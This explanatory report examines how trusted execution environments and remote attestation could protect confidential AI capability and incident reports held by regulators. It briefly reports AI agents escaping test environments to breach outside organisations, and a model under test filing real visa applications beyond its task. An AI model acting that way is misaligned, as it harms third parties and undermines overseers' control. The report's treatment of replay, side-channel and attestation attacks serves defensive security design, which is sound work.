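# Trusted execution environments and attestation for confidential AI reports to regulators

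## What AI developers report to regulators and who could leak it

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected area of a computer where a program runs hidden from the operating system and the machine's operator. Attestation proves to a remote party which program is in the TEE and that the hardware protecting it is genuine. Chipmakers and cloud companies sell the two together as confidential computing, mainly to customers such as banks and hospitals that want to process secrets on machines they do not control.

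AI regulation is a newer possible use for TEEs. Developers of the most capable AI models now send governments information on what those models can do, how their safeguards have failed and what dangers the companies see in using the models themselves. A regulator that gathers such reports from every leading developer holds information that rivals, criminals and foreign intelligence services would pay for. How much a TEE could protect the reports depends on what they contain, how they are sent and who handles them, which differ between the EU, California and the US federal government.

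### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", in practice the most advanced ones. These companies answer to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* list what providers must send to the AI Office, all of it through EU SEND, a web platform for exchanging files:

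- notifications that a model falls in the systemic-risk class, and requests to reassess that label
- reports of serious incidents
- the Safety and Security Framework, in which a company sets out how it tests for and handles severe risks, and the Model Report, which applies that framework to one model (both come from the EU's voluntary Code of Practice)
- from companies that have not signed the Code, an account of how they intend to comply with the Act

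A spy would probably choose the Model Report, because it is where a developer describes a single model, the risks it looked for and why it found them acceptable. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that neglect their duties under the Act.

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who helps apply the Act to keep the information they obtain confidential and to protect, among other things, trade secrets, source code and national security interests. Authorities must request only the data they strictly need, take adequate cybersecurity measures and delete the data once it has served its purpose. The article does not prescribe any technology for meeting these duties. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) extends the same duties to the outside experts whom the Commission may appoint to evaluate models,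 and requires the Commission to review an expert's security arrangements before appointing them.

That regulation also sets rules for sending documents. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. It governs model evaluations and proceedings that may end in a fine, so it does not clearly apply to every routine report. Under Article 14, documents to and from the Commission are sent digitally, with registered mail and then hand delivery as fallbacks, and the sender must add at least one qualified electronic signature. This kind of signature relies on a certificate from a supervised provider and has the legal force of a handwritten one. It shows who signed the file and whether anyone has changed it since, but it does not keep the contents secret. Article 14 does not require encryption, though the Commission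 may issue technical specifications.

Under Article 14, the Commission treats a document as never received if the file does not open, its signature fails to verify or it contains malware. Someone's software must therefore inspect the readable contents on arrival. If a developer attaches attack code that its model wrote, the Commission could treat that evidence as never received.

On its page for AI providers, the European Commission promises that its EU SEND platform ensures confidentiality, integrity and authenticity. The Commission's competition department uses the same platform for merger and antitrust files, and its *EU SEND* page lists message encryption, checksums (short codes that reveal whether a file changed on the way), two-factor login and traceability. Neither page identifies who can decrypt a message. That is the most important detail here, because encryption that the platform's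 own administrators can undo protects reports only from eavesdroppers.

The documentation of eTrustEx, which EU SEND replaced in the competition department in November 2023, is more specific. According to the European Commission's *eTrustEx WEB Component Offering Description* (2019), files travelled over HTTPS, the encryption that browsers use for secure websites, and a central node stored and forwarded each message. The system also supported end-to-end encryption, in which the sender encrypts a file with the recipient's public key so that only the recipient's private key can decrypt it. According to the Commission's user guide, *eTrustEx* (2019), an administrator set end-to-end encryption for each pair of correspondents to level 0 (not required) or level 2 (mandatory). The recipient was a "party", meaning an organisation or a part of one, and every user of that party could access the same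 messages. Attachments became unavailable after 12 weeks.

If EU SEND kept this design, a Model Report sent over a level-0 channel would be stored on a central server, where administrators could probably read it. Over a level-2 channel, the server would hold only encrypted files, but anyone in the receiving unit with an account and the right certificate could open them and save them on an office computer. The Commission's two public pages do not show whether EU SEND kept this design or which level the AI Office uses.

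### California

Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), an agency better known for responding to wildfires and earthquakes. Section 22757.13 of the state's Business and Professions Code, which the legal database CounselStack reproduces, creates two reporting channels.

In the first stream, developers of frontier models must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must report it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, which may be the police. The form need only include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain statement, and whether the company was using the model internally. Members of the public can also file reports. In the second stream, large developers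 submit summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using a model inside the company, whether or not it has been released. These are due every three months by default, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, though a developer may set another reasonable schedule.

The two have unequal legal protection. For reports on internal use, subdivision (b) requires Cal OES to take "all necessary precautions" to limit access to staff with "a specific need to know" and to guard against unauthorised access. This comes closer than any other text discussed here to describing what an enclave (one running instance of a TEE) is for. But it sets the result and leaves the method to Cal OES, which could try to meet the duty with a password and a staff memo. If an administrator could then open every file on the server, that would be hard to reconcile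 with the wording, but nobody would notice.

Subdivision (b) does not mention incident reports. Like the internal-use summaries, these reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, but the rule on sharing them is looser. Cal OES or the Attorney General may send them to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must also produce a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Cal OES describes its portal as secure and the submissions as confidential, but its page does not mention encryption.

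Cal OES can also designate a federal rule as equivalent or stricter, and a developer that declares it will follow that rule then satisfies the California duty without necessarily reporting to California. The confidentiality terms would then depend on what the federal government offers.

### The US federal government

At the federal level one channel is voluntary by design, and officials have changed course on the other within weeks.

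President Trump signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, on 2 June 2026. The order directs agencies to build a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross the threshold to become "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom the developers and the government choose together. Under the order, none of this may be read as a licensing requirement. Part of the sensitive material originates with the government, because agencies run the tests. The order lets them share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

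The order makes access to the models subject to "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection" requirements. It is the only one of these legal texts to mention insider risk explicitly, but how much protection it requires depends on how "appropriate" is interpreted. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order because the NSA director both sets the threshold and applies it, and because there are no public criteria for trusted partners. The lack of criteria bears more directly on leaks, because trusted partners get advanced models before the public does and outsiders cannot tell what security they had to demonstrate first.

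The second channel grew out of an accident that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. A model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but when the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that it filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them. The Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force on AI, responded by telling all AI companies to disclose and remedy such incidents. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) relays an Axios report that the task force called this a national security obligation and named no penalties. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes the directive as a rare effort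 by this administration to exert more power over the industry.

Work on a system for receiving the reports came afterwards. The task force adopted its charter in mid-October, which started a 120-day window for its work, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. It assigned Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, to build a system through which companies warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards). The first official meeting discussed no new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. By mid-November, the task force was advising agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that report voluntarily, while Michael was still working on the protocols with the companies, according to *White House Eases AI Liability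 to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news post by the software company Emergent. The demand for reports has therefore come before any settled terms of confidentiality. At the end of November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) still described companies as deciding for themselves how, when and what to report.

As the liability offer suggests, a developer may keep quiet for fear that a report will leak or that the regulator will read it and open a case. Better technical protection would ease only the fear of a leak.

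### Why the contents are sensitive

The sensitive part of these reports is capability information, meaning facts about what a model can do, how its developer tested it and how someone could misuse it. Some other details don't need hiding because they are often already public, such as the fact that an incident occurred on a certain date.

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the attack came from agents running on two of its own models, one of them unreleased, during an internal evaluation (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). The German broadcaster DW reported that the models had escaped their test environment, and that Anthropic, after checking its own records, found three cases in which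 a Claude model had also escaped and breached outside organisations. A complete report to a regulator on such an event could contain three things worth stealing.

One is a test result that shows a dangerous skill. Suppose a developer reports that an unreleased model can break into a certain class of server without human help. A foreign intelligence service that saw the report would learn which company's model is worth stealing. A rival laboratory would have proof that the skill is within reach, and could use the description of the test (what tools the model had, how many attempts it got) as a partial guide to bringing out the same skill in another model. This kind of information stays sensitive for a long time, because knowing that something is possible is useful even after the model is obsolete.

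Another is an unpatched weakness in a safeguard, such as a jailbreak or a hole in the test environment. Criminals could use it at once if the model is already on sale. It becomes much less useful once the developer fixes it, but a report filed within California's 24-hour deadline will often reach the authorities before the fix is finished, and one filed on day 15 may too.

The last is plans for unreleased models: that a model exists, roughly how capable it is, and when it will launch. These details are secret only until launch, and pre-release access under Executive Order 14409 necessarily reveals some of them. Competitors could use them to adjust their own launches. If the developer's shares trade publicly, an official or contractor who knows the launch date could trade on it.

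### The stages of a report and the people at each one

The channels differ in law, but a report passes through much the same stages in all of them.

| Stage | Where the report is | Who could leak or falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared | The developer's own systems | Staff who ran the tests; managers who soften or omit a result |
| Sent | The network between developer and regulator | An eavesdropper; an impostor who files in the developer's name |
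| Received | The regulator's portal | Portal administrators; the company that hosts the portal; anyone with an account in the receiving unit |
| Stored | File servers and backups | System administrators; an intruder with a stolen login; someone who swaps in an older version |
| Analysed | The memory and screens of the machines where analysts work | Analysts; outside experts; whoever controls those machines |
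| Shared | Other agencies, legislators, parties to a legal case | Each new recipient, and anyone who has broken into that recipient's systems |
| Published | A public summary | Drafters who reveal too much or misstate what they read |

The developer, listed first in the table, has the strongest motive to falsify a report. No later protection can correct a report that was false when the company wrote it. A qualified signature does make the company accountable for the report, because it cannot deny having sent that exact text. The signature also helps against tampering in the regulator's archive, since an administrator who edits the stored file invalidates the signature. However, California expressly allows amended reports, and an administrator could delete an amended report and leave the original in place without invalidating any signature.

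Developers also keep copies. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes that signatories of the EU Code of Practice commit to storing their model documentation securely for at least ten years. A thief who wants one company's secrets can therefore target the company, however well the regulator protects its copy. The regulator adds a further risk because it holds several competing firms' reports under one set of administrators and may pay its security staff much less than the firms do. Intruders and insiders have taken confidential files from regulators before.

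The later stages deserve more worry than the earlier ones, I think it is fair to say on this evidence.

Well-tested encryption already protects reports sent from the developer to the portal. After that, more people gain access at almost every step, and the laws mostly rely on those people to keep their promises of confidentiality.

### Encryption at rest, in transit and in use

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. Engineers distinguish three situations in which data may need encryption.

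Encryption in transit, such as HTTPS, protects a report while it crosses a network. The developer's computer and the regulator's server agree on a key, so anyone who taps the line sees only scrambled bytes. The protection ends at the server, which decrypts the report.

Encryption at rest protects a report on a stolen disk or backup tape, because the thief can't read it without the key. But the server needs the key whenever an authorised user opens the file, so an intruder who takes over the running server can usually read the file too. End-to-end encryption improves on this because the portal and its disks never hold the key, and the report stays encrypted until it reaches the recipient's machine.

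Neither method requires special hardware. A network cable or disk can carry or store data without reading it, so the data can stay encrypted and the key can be kept elsewhere.

Analysis is different because ordinary software must decrypt a report into the machine's memory before it can search it, compare it with last quarter's or compute a statistic across five companies. While the readable text is in memory, anyone who controls the machine can copy it, including the administrator, the cloud company that rents out the hardware, and an intruder who has gained either one's privileges. Protecting data during this step is called encryption in use, and chipmakers designed TEEs to do it. The processor keeps the report encrypted in main memory and decrypts it only inside the chip, for the one program that has permission to work on it. Other cryptographic methods, of which fully homomorphic encryption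 is the best known, compute directly on encrypted data without a TEE, but for most tasks they are far slower than ordinary computation.

A TEE can therefore help a regulator only where a program does part of the work. If an official downloads a Model Report and reads it on an office laptop, protected memory on a server can't prevent a leak from the laptop or by the official.

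## How a processor keeps a program secret from the machine's owner

Suppose a regulator uses a program to read the Model Reports of five AI companies and compare their risk ratings. The program runs on a rented cloud server. Without a TEE, the server's operator could copy all five reports from memory.

### Why the host can normally read everything

An operating system decides when each program on a computer runs and which part of the memory it gets, so the processor gives the operating system a higher privilege level than the programs it manages. The operating system manages memory in pages, usually of 4,096 bytes. Each program uses its own set of addresses, and a page table translates them into physical addresses, the locations in the memory chips. One program cannot reach another's pages because its own table has no entry for them. But the operating system writes the tables, so an administrator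 who controls it can add an entry for any page and read the contents.

A cloud server has a further layer of software, the hypervisor, which the provider uses to divide the server into virtual machines and run them. Each virtual machine works like a complete computer, with its own operating system and page tables. The hypervisor keeps a second set of page tables underneath these. It can pause a virtual machine, copy its whole memory to a file, and read its registers, the small stores inside the processor that hold the values in use at that moment.

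The hypervisor needs much of this power to do its job, and data can leak even if the provider is honest. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*, an article on AMD's technology, points out that a software bug or a stray crash dump could also expose a customer's data, often without anyone noticing. Cloud companies respond with background checks and access audits. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), these controls are administrative and do not change the hypervisor's technical access.

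### Encrypting memory and blocking the host

In a TEE, the host (the party that operates the machine and the software outside the enclave) decides how much memory the enclave gets and when the enclave runs. The processor combines encryption with access rules to keep the host from reading or changing the contents of that memory.

The encryption happens in the memory controller, the part of the processor chip that all data passes through going to and from the memory chips. The processor keeps the key in hardware that no software can read, whatever its privilege level. A thief who removes the memory modules gets only ciphertext.

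Inside the chip, recently used data sits unencrypted in caches, which are small, fast memories that enclaves share with other software. Access rules therefore have to stop the host's software from reading an enclave's data from a cache. The enclave's registers also need protection, so before the host's software takes over from a paused enclave, the processor or the chipmaker's firmware saves them in protected memory.

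Access rules also prevent tampering, which encryption alone does not. Without them, a host that cannot read a page could still overwrite it with junk or put back an old copy. It could also change the page tables so that the address where the program expects one company's rating leads to another company's. AMD (2020) explains that such a change does not by itself let the host break into the virtual machine, but the software inside then works with wrong data and behaves in ways that are hard to predict.

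Reports enter an enclave and results leave it through shared pages that the host can read, so the software at both ends must encrypt them with a protocol such as HTTPS.

### The main designs and what each must trust

The trusted computing base is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. The main designs differ mostly in what it includes.

**Intel SGX**, released in 2015, protects part of a single program, called an enclave, in a reserved area of memory. Other software cannot write to this area, and if it tries to read, the processor returns a fixed value instead of the contents. The operating system still manages the page tables, but the processor keeps its own record of which enclave owns each page and at what address the page belongs, and refuses any access that does not match. The trusted computing base is small, consisting only of the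 processor, its firmware and the code in the enclave. But an enclave can't contain an operating system, so programmers at first had to rewrite their software for SGX. Later frameworks made this easier. A short program that compares risk ratings would suit SGX, but a document archive with a database and a search engine would be harder to move.

**AMD SEV-SNP** protects a whole virtual machine, so existing applications can run in it unchanged. A small separate processor on the same chip, the AMD Secure Processor, creates a different encryption key for each virtual machine. The hypervisor keeps control of its page tables, but the hardware checks the result against a Reverse Map Table. This table has a 16-byte entry for each 4,096-byte page of memory, recording who owns the page, at which of the owner's addresses it belongs, and whether the virtual machine has accepted it. Only the owner can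 write to a page. Asad and colleagues trace how this exposes a host that tries to swap one page for another:

1. The virtual machine stores a company's rating at one of its addresses. The table entry for the physical page behind that address has the right owner, the right address and the mark "accepted".
2. The host assigns a different physical page to the same address. The hardware always marks a newly assigned page as not accepted, and the host cannot change that mark.
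3. The host edits its page tables so that the address leads to the new page.
4. The virtual machine tries to read the rating. The hardware finds the missing mark, blocks the access and raises an error.
5. The operating system inside the virtual machine has already accepted a page at this address, so the error can only mean that the host made a swap. The operating system should shut down.

If the virtual machine accepted the new page instead, the host could switch between the two pages at will. The guarantee therefore depends on AMD's hardware and on correct software inside the virtual machine, including a full operating system whose flaws are as exploitable as on any other computer. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud* reports that encryption and table checks together slowed three standard benchmarks by about 2 to 4% on AMD's third-generation server chips.

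**Intel TDX** also protects a whole virtual machine, but the hypervisor doesn't manage the page tables for private memory. It has to request changes from the TDX module, which is Intel-signed software that runs in a special processor mode. *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023) also describes an ownership bit for each 64 bytes of memory. Software outside the protected mode that reads memory with this bit set gets a fixed pattern instead of the ciphertext. The host can still destroy data by overwriting the memory, but it can't alter the data undetected, because the virtual machine gets an error when it next reads that spot. The trusted computing base contains the processor, the TDX module and everything in the virtual machine.

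**Arm CCA** is the equivalent for processors based on Arm's designs. It runs confidential virtual machines in "Realms" and uses a Granule Protection Table to record which security zone each page of memory belongs to. Firmware called the Monitor, which runs at the highest privilege level, controls the table. Neither the hypervisor nor an ordinary operating system can edit the table directly. Because Arm licenses its designs to other companies, a customer has to trust the chip's maker and whoever wrote its firmware, as well as Arm.

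**AWS Nitro Enclaves** let a customer who rents a virtual machine from Amazon's cloud split off some of its processor cores and memory into a second, isolated virtual machine. This enclave has no disk, no network connection and no way to log in, only a local channel to the machine it came from. The customer relies on Amazon's hypervisor and Nitro hardware to enforce the separation. This helps a regulator that mainly worries about its own administrators, who control the rented machine but cannot look inside the enclave, though it does little for one that distrusts Amazon.

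| Design | What it protects | What enforces the page rules | Trusted besides the processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Part of one program | The processor's own page records | The enclave's code |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine | Hardware checks against the Reverse Map Table | Secure Processor firmware; the whole virtual machine |
| Intel TDX | A virtual machine | The TDX module and ownership bits | The TDX module; the whole virtual machine |
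| Arm CCA | A virtual machine | The Granule Protection Table | The Monitor and other protected firmware; the whole virtual machine |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | A virtual machine split off from the customer's own | Amazon's hypervisor and Nitro hardware | Amazon, as designer and operator; the enclave's software |

In every design, the program inside can leak the secret. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) gives the example of a personal AI assistant that runs in a Nitro Enclave but sends its prompts to another company's model. That company reads the prompts even though the enclave works as intended.

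Moving from an ordinary cloud server to SEV-SNP or TDX removes the need to trust the hypervisor, the provider's management software and its remote administrators not to leak a report. The remaining trust is mostly in the chipmaker, and Asad and colleagues describe the result as trading trust in many parties for concentrated trust in one. They also note that the company running the hypervisor usually owns the building, so users must still trust it not to attack the running hardware, even though the design protects against its hypervisor. How much this exception matters depends on what the memory encryption can do without the access rules.

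### Why server designs gave up freshness

Freshness is the assurance that data read back is the latest version written. The first version of SGX checked for this cryptographically, but the designs that now run on servers do not.

Their memory encryption works on blocks of 16 bytes and can be written as

C = E(K, address, P)

where P is the readable block, K the secret key, address the block's physical location, and C the ciphertext that goes to the memory chip. In the form that AMD has used, according to Wilke (2025), in *Security Analysis of Confidential VMs on Modern Server Architectures*, the full formula is C = AES(K, P ⊕ T) ⊕ T. AES is a standard cipher, T is a secret value that the processor derives from the address, and ⊕ combines two blocks bit by bit. Because of T, the same text produces different ciphertext at different addresses. Nothing in the formula depends on when the program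 wrote the block.

Suppose the comparison program keeps one company's rating at address 8192. The ciphertexts below are invented and shortened.

| Step | What the program writes | What the memory chip holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The company files its report | RISK LEVEL: LOW | 9f3c… |
| 2. It amends the report | RISK LEVEL: HIGH | 41d7… |
| 3. It withdraws the amendment | RISK LEVEL: LOW | 9f3c… |

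Someone who can watch the memory chip but has no key sees that the value changed and then changed back. If they learn from another source that the rating in step 1 was "low", they know that 9f3c… means "low" at this address until the key changes. Intel (2026) acknowledges this in a technical paper and compares the method to a codebook with a separate dictionary for each 16-byte block.

An attacker who can also write to the chip can do more. Suppose they copy 9f3c… after step 1 and put it back after step 2. The program reads address 8192, and the processor decrypts the block with the right key and the right address:

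D(K, 8192, 9f3c…) = RISK LEVEL: LOW

The decryption succeeds because the ciphertext is genuine, although it is out of date. The regulator's comparison now shows a low rating for a company that has just reported a high one.

A check code alone doesn't prevent replay, in which an attacker puts back old ciphertext. The processor could compute a short code from the ciphertext, the address and a secret key, and store it alongside the data. Altered ciphertext would almost certainly fail the check. This provides integrity, the assurance that nobody has changed the data. But an attacker who puts back old ciphertext can put back its old code too. TDX has an optional mode that uses 28-bit codes of this kind, but Intel's table of protections lists neither that mode nor the standard one as preventing replay by a physical attacker.

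Early SGX added a counter, n, which increased with every write, so that in effect C = E(K, address, n, P). The same text written twice gave two different ciphertexts, and an old ciphertext no longer matched the current counter. The counters took up too much room to keep inside the processor, so they were stored in memory, where an attacker could have restored an old counter along with the old data. To prevent this, Intel arranged the counters in a tree in which each level protected the counters below it. The top of the tree stayed inside the processor, out of reach of an attacker with access to the memory chips. Restoring any old part of the tree therefore left a mismatch further up.

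This protection was strong, but it required extra memory and memory traffic. The processor had to check a path through the tree whenever it fetched data from protected memory, and update the path when it wrote data back. By Wilke's account, the tree and the check codes took up roughly 25% extra memory, and SGX limited all the enclaves on a machine to a combined 256 MB of protected memory. Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2021), in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*, give Intel's reasons for abandoning the tree. Adding another level would have multiplied the protected memory by eight but increased memory traffic further, and customers had begun to put whole applications into enclaves. Without the tree, server SGX can protect up to 512 GB per processor, about 2,000 times the old limit.

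Intel and AMD now rely on access rules to keep the host's software from replaying old data. If the host cannot write to an enclave's pages, it cannot put old ciphertext back. According to Johnson and colleagues, server SGX still protects confidentiality, integrity and freshness against software attacks, but it now protects only confidentiality against hardware attacks, and only if the attacker sees the ciphertext once. SEV-SNP has the same limit. Asad and colleagues' claim that a virtual machine never reads stale data holds against a host that attacks through software, but not against someone who fits a device between the processor and the memory modules, as De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) did in *DDRop*.

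The access rules must also stop the host from reading encrypted memory, or it can watch for repeated ciphertexts. SGX and TDX block these reads. SEV-SNP originally did not, because AMD considered encryption sufficient protection. Newer AMD chips can hide the ciphertext from the host, but only if the operator has turned the feature on.

Giving up freshness for more memory was probably right for most cloud customers, because their software could not have run at all in a TEE limited to 256 MB. A regulator might instead accept a slower program in return for freshness, and the text of five Model Reports might well fit into 256 MB. But Intel dropped the original SGX from its desktop and laptop processors with the 12th generation, and none of the current server designs offers the same freshness guarantee.

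### What the host can still see

Even when every protection works, the host learns a good deal from running the machine.

If a developer sends reports directly to the enclave, the host can see the sender's network address and the time and approximate size of each file. A large upload from one company late on a Sunday, a day after rumours of an accident, suggests what the file contains. The host also sees how much memory the enclave uses and how long it runs.

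The host can often see which pages the program uses, too. Because it manages the memory, it can make a page temporarily unavailable. When the program next needs that page, the processor raises a fault. This shows the host which page was needed, but not what it contains. TDX does not prevent this. Its module controls the private page tables, but Wilke notes that the hypervisor can still have the module block an address temporarily. In a 2021 presentation for AMD, Singh listed page faults among the side channels that SEV-SNP does not cover. Early SGX used stronger encryption, but Gueron (2016), who presented the encryption's design for Intel, noted that it did not hide when the processor wrote data or to which physical address.

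If each company's report occupies its own pages, and the program opens a report in full only when the company has declared a dangerous capability, the host can work out which companies have done so without decrypting anything. Having the program read all five reports in full, in the same order every time, can prevent this. Padding every upload to one standard size and sending uploads on a fixed schedule would hide much of what else the host can observe. These measures take extra time and bandwidth, and a fixed schedule does not suit an incident report due within 24 hours. They also don't hide finer signals, such as the traces a program leaves in shared caches, which require more careful programming.

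The host can switch the enclave off. AMD states that a hypervisor can end a virtual machine at any time, and a cloud company needs that power to keep control of its own computers. A hostile or careless host could therefore delay an urgent report, even though it couldn't read it. A second enclave with a different provider, or another way for developers to file, would remedy this.

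## How attestation proves which program is running, and what it leaves unproved

A developer about to upload a Model Report cannot see what is running on the regulator's server. The intake program might be running on an ordinary machine with no TEE, or the enclave might hold a program that copies every report to a shared drive. Attestation lets the developer check for both problems remotely before sending anything.

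*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, is a document from the internet's technical standards body that names the parties to attestation. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself. The relying party must decide whether to trust that machine, and the verifier examines the evidence on the relying party's behalf. Here the attester is the enclave running the regulator's intake program, and the relying party is the developer.

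### Measuring the program

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length, called a hash, which is 384 bits long in most current server designs. Changing one letter of the file produces an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. An enclave's measurement is a hash of what it loaded.

An enclave usually loads several pieces of software in turn. To cover them all with one number, the hardware keeps a register and extends it with each piece:

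m′ = H(m ‖ x)

Here m is the register's present value, x is the next piece of software (or its hash), ‖ means joining the two end to end, and m′ is the new value. Software can extend the register but can't set it to a value of its choice. With made-up values, the start of the intake system might look like this:

| Piece loaded (x) | Register afterwards |
|---|---|
| None yet | 0000… |
| The virtual machine's firmware | a41c… |
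| The operating system | 7be0… |
| The intake program | 52d9… |

Suppose an administrator swaps in a version of the intake program that keeps extra copies. The last line becomes, say, c08f…. Loading the genuine program afterwards doesn't restore 52d9…, because the register then holds H(c08f… ‖ genuine program), which is a different number. To get back to 52d9…, the administrator would have to find an x for which H(c08f… ‖ x) = 52d9…, which takes around 2³⁸⁴ attempts for a 384-bit hash.

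An altered program cannot misreport itself, because each layer measures the next one before starting it. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, a computer's built-in code measures the program that loads the operating system, and that program then measures the operating system. Nothing measures the first layer, so everyone has to trust it.

AMD SEV-SNP hardware measures the virtual machine's memory only at launch. Intel TDX also measures it at launch, but adds four registers that software inside the virtual machine can extend while it runs. If the launch measurement on an AMD machine covers only the firmware, and the firmware doesn't check the operating system before starting it, the developer learns nothing about the operating system or the intake program.

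### Signing and checking the attestation report

The exchange between developer and enclave takes less than a second:

1. The developer picks a long random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the enclave.
2. The enclave requests an attestation report containing the nonce. The hardware adds the measurement and the version numbers of its firmware, and signs the whole with a private key that the host cannot read. (On Intel's designs, a small enclave written by Intel does the signing.)
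3. The enclave sends back the report with a chain of certificates. The manufacturer's root key certifies an intermediate key, which certifies the key of this particular chip.
4. The verifier checks each signature up to the root key, of which it already holds a copy.
5. It compares the firmware versions with the manufacturer's list of versions that have no known serious flaw.
6. It checks that the nonce is the one the developer sent.
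7. It compares the measurement with the value it expects, 52d9….

The developer uploads its file only if all four checks succeed. Each catches a problem that the others miss:

| What happened | Signatures | Firmware version | Nonce | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing is wrong | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Someone altered the intake program | Pass | Pass | Pass | **Fail** |
| The host runs outdated firmware | Pass | **Fail** | Pass | Pass |
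| The host replays last month's report | Pass | Pass | **Fail** | Pass |
| The host edits the measurement in a new report | **Fail** | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Replay is the easiest of these frauds. A host could save a genuine report, replace the program and present the saved report to every developer that asks. Only the nonce reveals the replay. The firmware check matters because a chip with a known flaw still produces genuine signatures, and Gloria Z argues that machines on old versions should count as insecure as soon as a patch appears. A host can't just claim to run a newer version. AMD, for instance, derives each chip's signing key partly from the firmware version, so old firmware cannot sign with the new version's key.

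Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, tested parts of this process on AWS Nitro Enclaves. Their enclave ran a safety filter for AI agents and put a hash of each input and output into the attestation report. They changed a line of the filter's code 10 times, a random byte of the report 100 times and the output 100 times, and the checks caught every change. Producing a report took about 98 milliseconds and checking one took 5, so a developer could easily run a check before every upload. The tests confirm that the checks work as designed, but they did not include any attack on the hardware.

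The verifier must also check that the attestation report is tied to the connection, or a dishonest server could pass along a report from someone else's enclave.

### Who should be the verifier

Checking the evidence requires knowledge of each chip's firmware, certificates and known flaws. *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026), which drafts a format for distributing expected values, calls it unrealistic for every relying party to do this alone. But a company that trains frontier models can probably manage it, and *RFC 9334* allows one organisation to be both relying party and verifier. The regulator's own IT department should not run the verifier, because the developer would then be relying on the people whose machine it wants to check.

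*RFC 9334* also describes two routes for the evidence. In the "background-check" model, the developer receives the evidence and forwards it to a verifier, as an employer might check a candidate's references. In the "passport" model, the enclave obtains a verdict in advance and shows it to everyone. A passport is convenient when thousands of users connect, but the verdict can be out of date by the time someone reads it. A regulator that receives reports from a handful of companies a few times a year would gain little from using passports.

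Either way, the check fails if the verifier is offline when needed. A developer facing California's 24-hour deadline would need to agree beforehand on a second verifier or another way to file.

### How the developer learns what the hash means

If the regulator announces only that the right measurement is 52d9…, the developer can confirm that the enclave runs the announced program but can't tell what that program does. To find out, someone has to read the source code and check that it produces that measurement.

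Reproducible builds make that connection. A compiler turns source code into the file that the machine runs. Compiling the same source twice often gives slightly different files, because the result can depend on the compiler's version, the libraries and the time of the build. In a reproducible build, the publisher fixes every input, including the compiler and all libraries, so that anyone who repeats the build gets an identical file. The developer's engineers can then read the regulator's published source, build it, calculate the measurement and check whether it is 52d9….

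Gloria Z notes that full reproducibility is still unusual. A common substitute is a build service such as GitHub Actions, which compiles the code and signs a statement identifying the source it used. That takes less work, but the developer must also trust the build service.

Even if the published source is clean, the regulator, or an intruder in its systems, could load a different program into the enclave when a particular company connects and give that company the matching hash. A transparency log, a public list to which entries can be added but never removed, makes this hard to hide. The regulator enters each release in the log, and developers refuse any measurement that isn't there. The log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single hash remains. About 20 hashes are then enough to prove that a log of a million releases contains a particular one. Outsiders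 compare their copies of the final hash to check that everyone sees the same list. A malicious release could still go into the log, but every other developer and auditor could find it there.

Regulators may have a reason to keep some of the source code secret. Jin and colleagues point out that because their filter has to be open source, a dishonest operator can study it to find inputs that slip through. If the intake program also flagged suspicious reports, a company with something to hide could word its report to avoid the flags. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes a solution to the same problem for a public agency that scores grant proposals with an AI model. Applicants don't see the model or the scoring rules, but an independent auditor can verify which versions the enclave used. For AI reporting, regulators could sensibly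 publish the code that receives, stores and releases files, and keep only the flagging rules secret, to be checked by an auditor whom the developers accept.

Every update, including an urgent security patch, changes the measurement. Regulators would have to publish the new source code and log entry before switching to the new version, or developers' systems would stop sending reports.

### Bugs

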